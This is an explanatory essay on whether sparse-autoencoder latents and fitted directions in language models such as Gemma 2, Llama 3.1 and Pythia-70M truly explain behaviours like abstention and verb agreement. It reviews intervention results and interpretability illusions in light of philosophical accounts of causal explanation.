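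Che and Li confirmed both the association and the control. On 400 questions about entities the model did not know, steering raised abstention from 33 to 79 percent. They then took 400 new questions and set the latent to a fixed value at the last token of the entity's name:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (highest value 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% |
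| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

Setting the latent to its natural value added only 1.5 points (95 percent interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it far beyond its natural range added 12 points, still much less than the 46 points from steering, probably because steering also edited every later token of the prompt. Che and Li did not test natural values across all those tokens, where the latent might have a larger effect.

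A separate test swapped the latent's values within 148 matched pairs of questions about known and unknown entities. Installing the value transferred 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. Both fractions are small, but the interval for installing runs up to 0.34, so these pairs alone are too few to show that the latent is irrelevant.

The evidence against the known-entity latent is stronger. The same question can name a computer game as "Battlefield Play4Free" or as "BFP4F". On 500 such pairs, the common name made the model's answers 11.2 points more accurate and also raised the known-entity latent. When Che and Li copied the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, accuracy changed by −0.2 points. When they copied the whole activation at the same place, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. The advantage was therefore carried by parts of the activation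 that an explanation naming only this latent would leave out.

The tests can detect an effect at natural values when there is one. Che and Li fitted a direction for refusal, and setting it to the average value it takes on prompts the model refuses raised refusals by 29 points.

### Features that pass

Marks and colleagues found 147 latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that influence whether it continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. Che and Li tested all 147 together on 232 pairs of sentence openings such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", using nouns that Marks and colleagues had not used. They measured the behaviour as the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's, like L in the toy network.

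The difference averaged −3.21 after plural subjects and 4.10 after singular ones. Installing the singular values after plural subjects raised it to 3.71, a shift of 0.95 of the natural contrast. Removing them after singular subjects lowered it to −2.85, also a shift of 0.95. Rescue recovered 0.88 of the change that an earlier edit had caused.

In a variant of the test, Che and Li set the latents to their average values for the opposite kind of subject and kept each activation's own remainder. This transferred about 0.96 of the contrast in both directions, so a remainder from a plural sentence hardly interferes with singular features. Random groups of the same size, matched for how often their latents fire, moved the score by only 0.28 to 0.65.

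This is an easy case because the openings are two tokens long and the 147 latents cover the output of every layer, so later layers have little chance to make up for an edit. We can't infer from this result how a large model finds the subject of a long sentence.

The result also depends on how researchers set the values in the model. Che and Li's decoder update adds each latent's direction to the activation, multiplied by the desired change in that latent's strength. Because the directions overlap, encoding the edited activation gives strengths slightly different from the requested ones. Their encoder-constrained update searches for an edit that brings every encoded strength within 0.001 of its requested value.

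The more exact edit reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. Later layers take the activation as input, not the autoencoder's description of it, and the two edits change the activation differently. Both edits produced the right verb on about 99 percent of pairs, but the average error in the score was 0.60 for the decoder update and 1.48 for the more exact edit. The difference between them therefore matters for explaining how strongly the model prefers one verb, but not for explaining only which verb it chooses.

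### Sufficient but not needed, and the reverse

The entity latents might have failed because the autoencoder had divided the concept badly. To check, Che and Li fitted a plain direction in two models by subtracting the average activation for known entities from the average for unknown ones. They ran the tests on 400 pairs of questions in Llama 3.1 8B and 148 in Gemma 2 2B:

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
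|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction in Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent in Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent in Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

In Llama, the direction's natural value is nearly enough to make the model abstain, but removing the direction has little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction has a large effect, but its natural value is not enough to make the model abstain.

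Two invented toy networks show how such results can arise. Let f and g both be 4 on questions about unknown entities and 0 on the others. In the first network, the score for abstaining is min(f + g, 4), so either feature is enough. Installing f alone raises the score from 0 to 4, an installation strength of 1. Removing f alone leaves the score at 4 because g is still present, a removal strength of 0. In the second network, the score is max(0, f + g − 4), so both features are necessary. Installing f alone leaves the score at 0, and removing f alone eliminates the whole contrast.

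Restoring a feature can show that it matters when removing it does not. In the "either" network, restoring f brings back the full score after an earlier edit sets both features to zero. Restoring the direction in Llama worked only partly. An earlier edit made the model answer 50 more of the 400 questions, and restoring the direction recovered only 13 of those abstentions, so some of the edit's effect must have bypassed this direction.

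A weak result from removal can therefore be misleading. The model may have redundant routes, as in the "either" network, or its later parts may compensate by changing what they do in response to the edit. Che and Li cite studies by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda that found compensation after edits to attention, and suggest that it could make the Llama direction look less important than it is. Woodward's remedy for backup causes, holding the other routes at their original values, would apply in both cases, but it requires knowing where the backups are.

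An edit may also cover too little of the model. Removing the refusal direction at one token of one layer lowered refusals by 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. An autoencoder may also spread a concept over many latents. If ten latents each supply a tenth of the effect, each would look unimportant when tested alone. Gemma's results are consistent with something like this, since the plain direction did much better on removal than either latent.

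A feature's effect can also depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes features that support an operation, such as copying, on whatever values the context supplies. A copying feature would promote different words in different prompts, so its average effect on any one word could be close to zero even though the model relies on it.

### When a successful edit misleads

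A successful swap can also be misleading, even with natural values. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that outputs its own input. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero, so only h₃ carries the signal to the output.

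If we take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ and replace its value at an input of 1 with its value at an input of 5, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction carried the input, though the network never uses it that way. The direction's value varies with the input because h₁ does, and this replacement transfers that variation to h₂, which is normally inactive.

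Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce Mary and John, mention that John gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. Earlier work had concluded that the neurons of layer 8 contribute almost nothing to the choice of "Mary". When they swapped all of those neurons' activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, the model's preference for the right name rose by 8 percent. But when they searched the same neurons for the most effective direction to swap, they found one that reduced the preference by 46.7 percent. After they deleted the part of this direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. Most of the effect therefore depended on a part of the direction that has no influence on the output by itself.

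Another possibility is that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and the swap separates them. The team considers this implausible as a general explanation, because such directions are likely to appear in any layer of neurons between two parts of a model that communicate.

They consider the running activation, which Che and Li edited, less prone to the illusion. In the running activation, a direction for the order of the names reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average. After the same kind of deletion, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5 percent.

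Using the running activation can still produce an activation that no input produces, because, as with exchanged remainders, parts that occur naturally on their own may not occur together. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common edits, including learned swaps and autoencoder reconstructions, move activations away from their natural values.

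They also built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changed the decision from B to A, as intended, but for one kind of input it did so only through a unit that never fires on natural inputs. In an extended version, the edit looked harmless until a signal from the context rose above 0.75, when the network switched to a third answer. Without the edit, the signal would have to reach 1. Tests using only contexts with a weak signal would miss this change.

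Grant and colleagues think some unnatural activations are harmless. If later layers ignore the displaced part, the edit still shows what those layers do. Whether the displacement matters depends on what claim the edit is meant to support. They recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activation and testing the edit in many contexts.

### Picking features by what they correlate with

Researchers usually start a search for features by looking for latents that become stronger when the model shows some behaviour, hoping that editing those latents will change the behaviour.

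*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations on natural inputs cannot in general determine what an edit will do. If a feature y is zero on every natural input, a network that computes x and one that computes x + 5y behave identically on natural data, but adding 1 to y changes only the second network's output, by 5. A feature that does vary on natural inputs may still have no causal role. If two features are always equal on natural inputs and the output depends only on the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, but editing it does nothing.

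They measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one autoencoder, on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They predicted an edit's effect both from a linear probe fitted to natural inputs and from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves slightly. The gradient's predictions were typically 3 to 5 percent as large as the probe's and matched the real effect of small steering steps almost exactly.

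When Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe in only 17 to 35 percent. The probe's figure is low partly because of the study's design. The probe read only the last token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the latents had an effect although the probe predicted practically none, mostly because those latents never fired on the last token. The gap in size is better evidence that association exaggerates a latent's importance.

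When the team steered a latent by its highest observed strength, the gradient nearly always gave the right direction, but at five times that strength it was off by more than half for most latents. Small edits near natural values therefore don't reliably predict the effects of strong steering, and strong steering is a poor guide to a latent's natural role.

A latent can point in the right direction and still not respond to the property it supposedly stands for. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a toy network trained to store 32 properties in eight numbers. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a property as recovered if some latent had a similarity of at least 0.90 to its true direction.

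The better autoencoder recovered all 22 properties, but two of the matching latents never fired when their property was present, although their similarity was above 0.999. In a deliberately worse autoencoder, this happened for 3 of 18 recovered properties. (The paper's headline figure of 77 percent comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired, but only one of the 17 had met the 0.90 standard.)

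The two latents failed because the toy network had stored some properties in pairs, with the two properties in opposite directions along one line. The autoencoder learned one latent per line, and because a latent's strength cannot be negative, it fired for only one property of the pair. Ablating it did not affect the other property. Steering it in the negative direction, however, raised that property in the output about 200 to 310 times as much as it moved the others. The direction therefore controls the property, though we cannot tell from the latent's strength whether the property is present.

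Bal also looked for 83 concepts in GPT-2 Small. Seven met a lower standard of 0.5. One of the seven matching latents never fired, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Some features predict a behaviour, influence it a little, and still don't explain it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched for latents that signal when Gemma 3 is about to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across eight datasets, probes on the latents distinguished wrong answers from right ones moderately well, ranking a wrong case above a right one about 72 percent of the time. They discarded latents that mainly tracked the answer letter, the prompt format or the topic, and tested the remaining 55 by setting each one to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

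When they edited the tokens of the question and the answer options, 0.189 percent of wrong answers became right, compared with 0.058 percent for random latents. The difference is real but very small. By the counts they report, these edits corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. The direction of the effects also changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

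For comparison, the team adapted HalluSAE, a method that selects features that predict errors. The features it selected shifted the model's preference between answers about ten times as much, but they corrected errors no more reliably, and 95.5 percent of them failed the team's check for dependence on format and other surface cues. A large shift in the output scores is evidence of control, but not that the feature explains why the model gets questions wrong.

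### Difference-makers for which behaviour?

On Strevens's account, a feature makes a difference if the behaviour no longer follows when we delete the feature from the premises. The 147 agreement latents pass this test for the choice of verb in Pythia-70M. With the latents at their singular values and the rest of the activation taken from a plural sentence, the model favoured the singular verb on 229 of 232 pairs. With the latents at their plural values, it favoured the plural verb on average. The latents are only approximately sufficient for the exact score, and whether an average error of 0.6 is acceptable depends on the margin.

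The known-entity latent does not explain why common names make Gemma more accurate. The unknown-entity latent probably does not explain why Gemma declines to answer about unfamiliar films, though the tests at a single token leave some room for doubt. But the unknown-entity latent does belong in any explanation of why Gemma abstains more often when somebody steers it. A paper that reports only the steering result has explained that increase, but not why Gemma declines to answer when nobody is steering it.

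The Llama direction is a harder case for Strevens. If two parts of the model are each enough to produce abstention, we can delete either from the premises but not both, and which one remains depends on which we try to delete first. A more accurate premise would be that at least one of them signals an unfamiliar entity. But Strevens's cohesion requirement counts against such either-or premises unless the two parts work in similar ways, and nobody has yet identified the other part in Llama.

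Woodward's more generous definition counts the unknown-entity latent as a cause of abstention, since some intervention on it changes whether the model abstains. But he also asks over what range a relation holds, and abstention barely changes as the latent varies within its natural range, then rises beyond it. The latent therefore doesn't explain why the model abstained on one film and not on another, because both values lie within the range where it makes little difference. The steering result still shows what happens when the latent is pushed beyond that range, which might be all an engineer needs to make the model more cautious.

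Batterman and Rice would be most struck by the disagreement between Llama and Gemma. Both models often decline to answer about unfamiliar entities, but directions that Che and Li found in the same way, at the same layer and token, played nearly opposite roles in the two. Anyone claiming that language models in general abstain by means of such a direction would have to explain why the differences between the models don't matter, and these results suggest they do. The agreement latents might support a general claim, but Che and Li tested them in only one small model.
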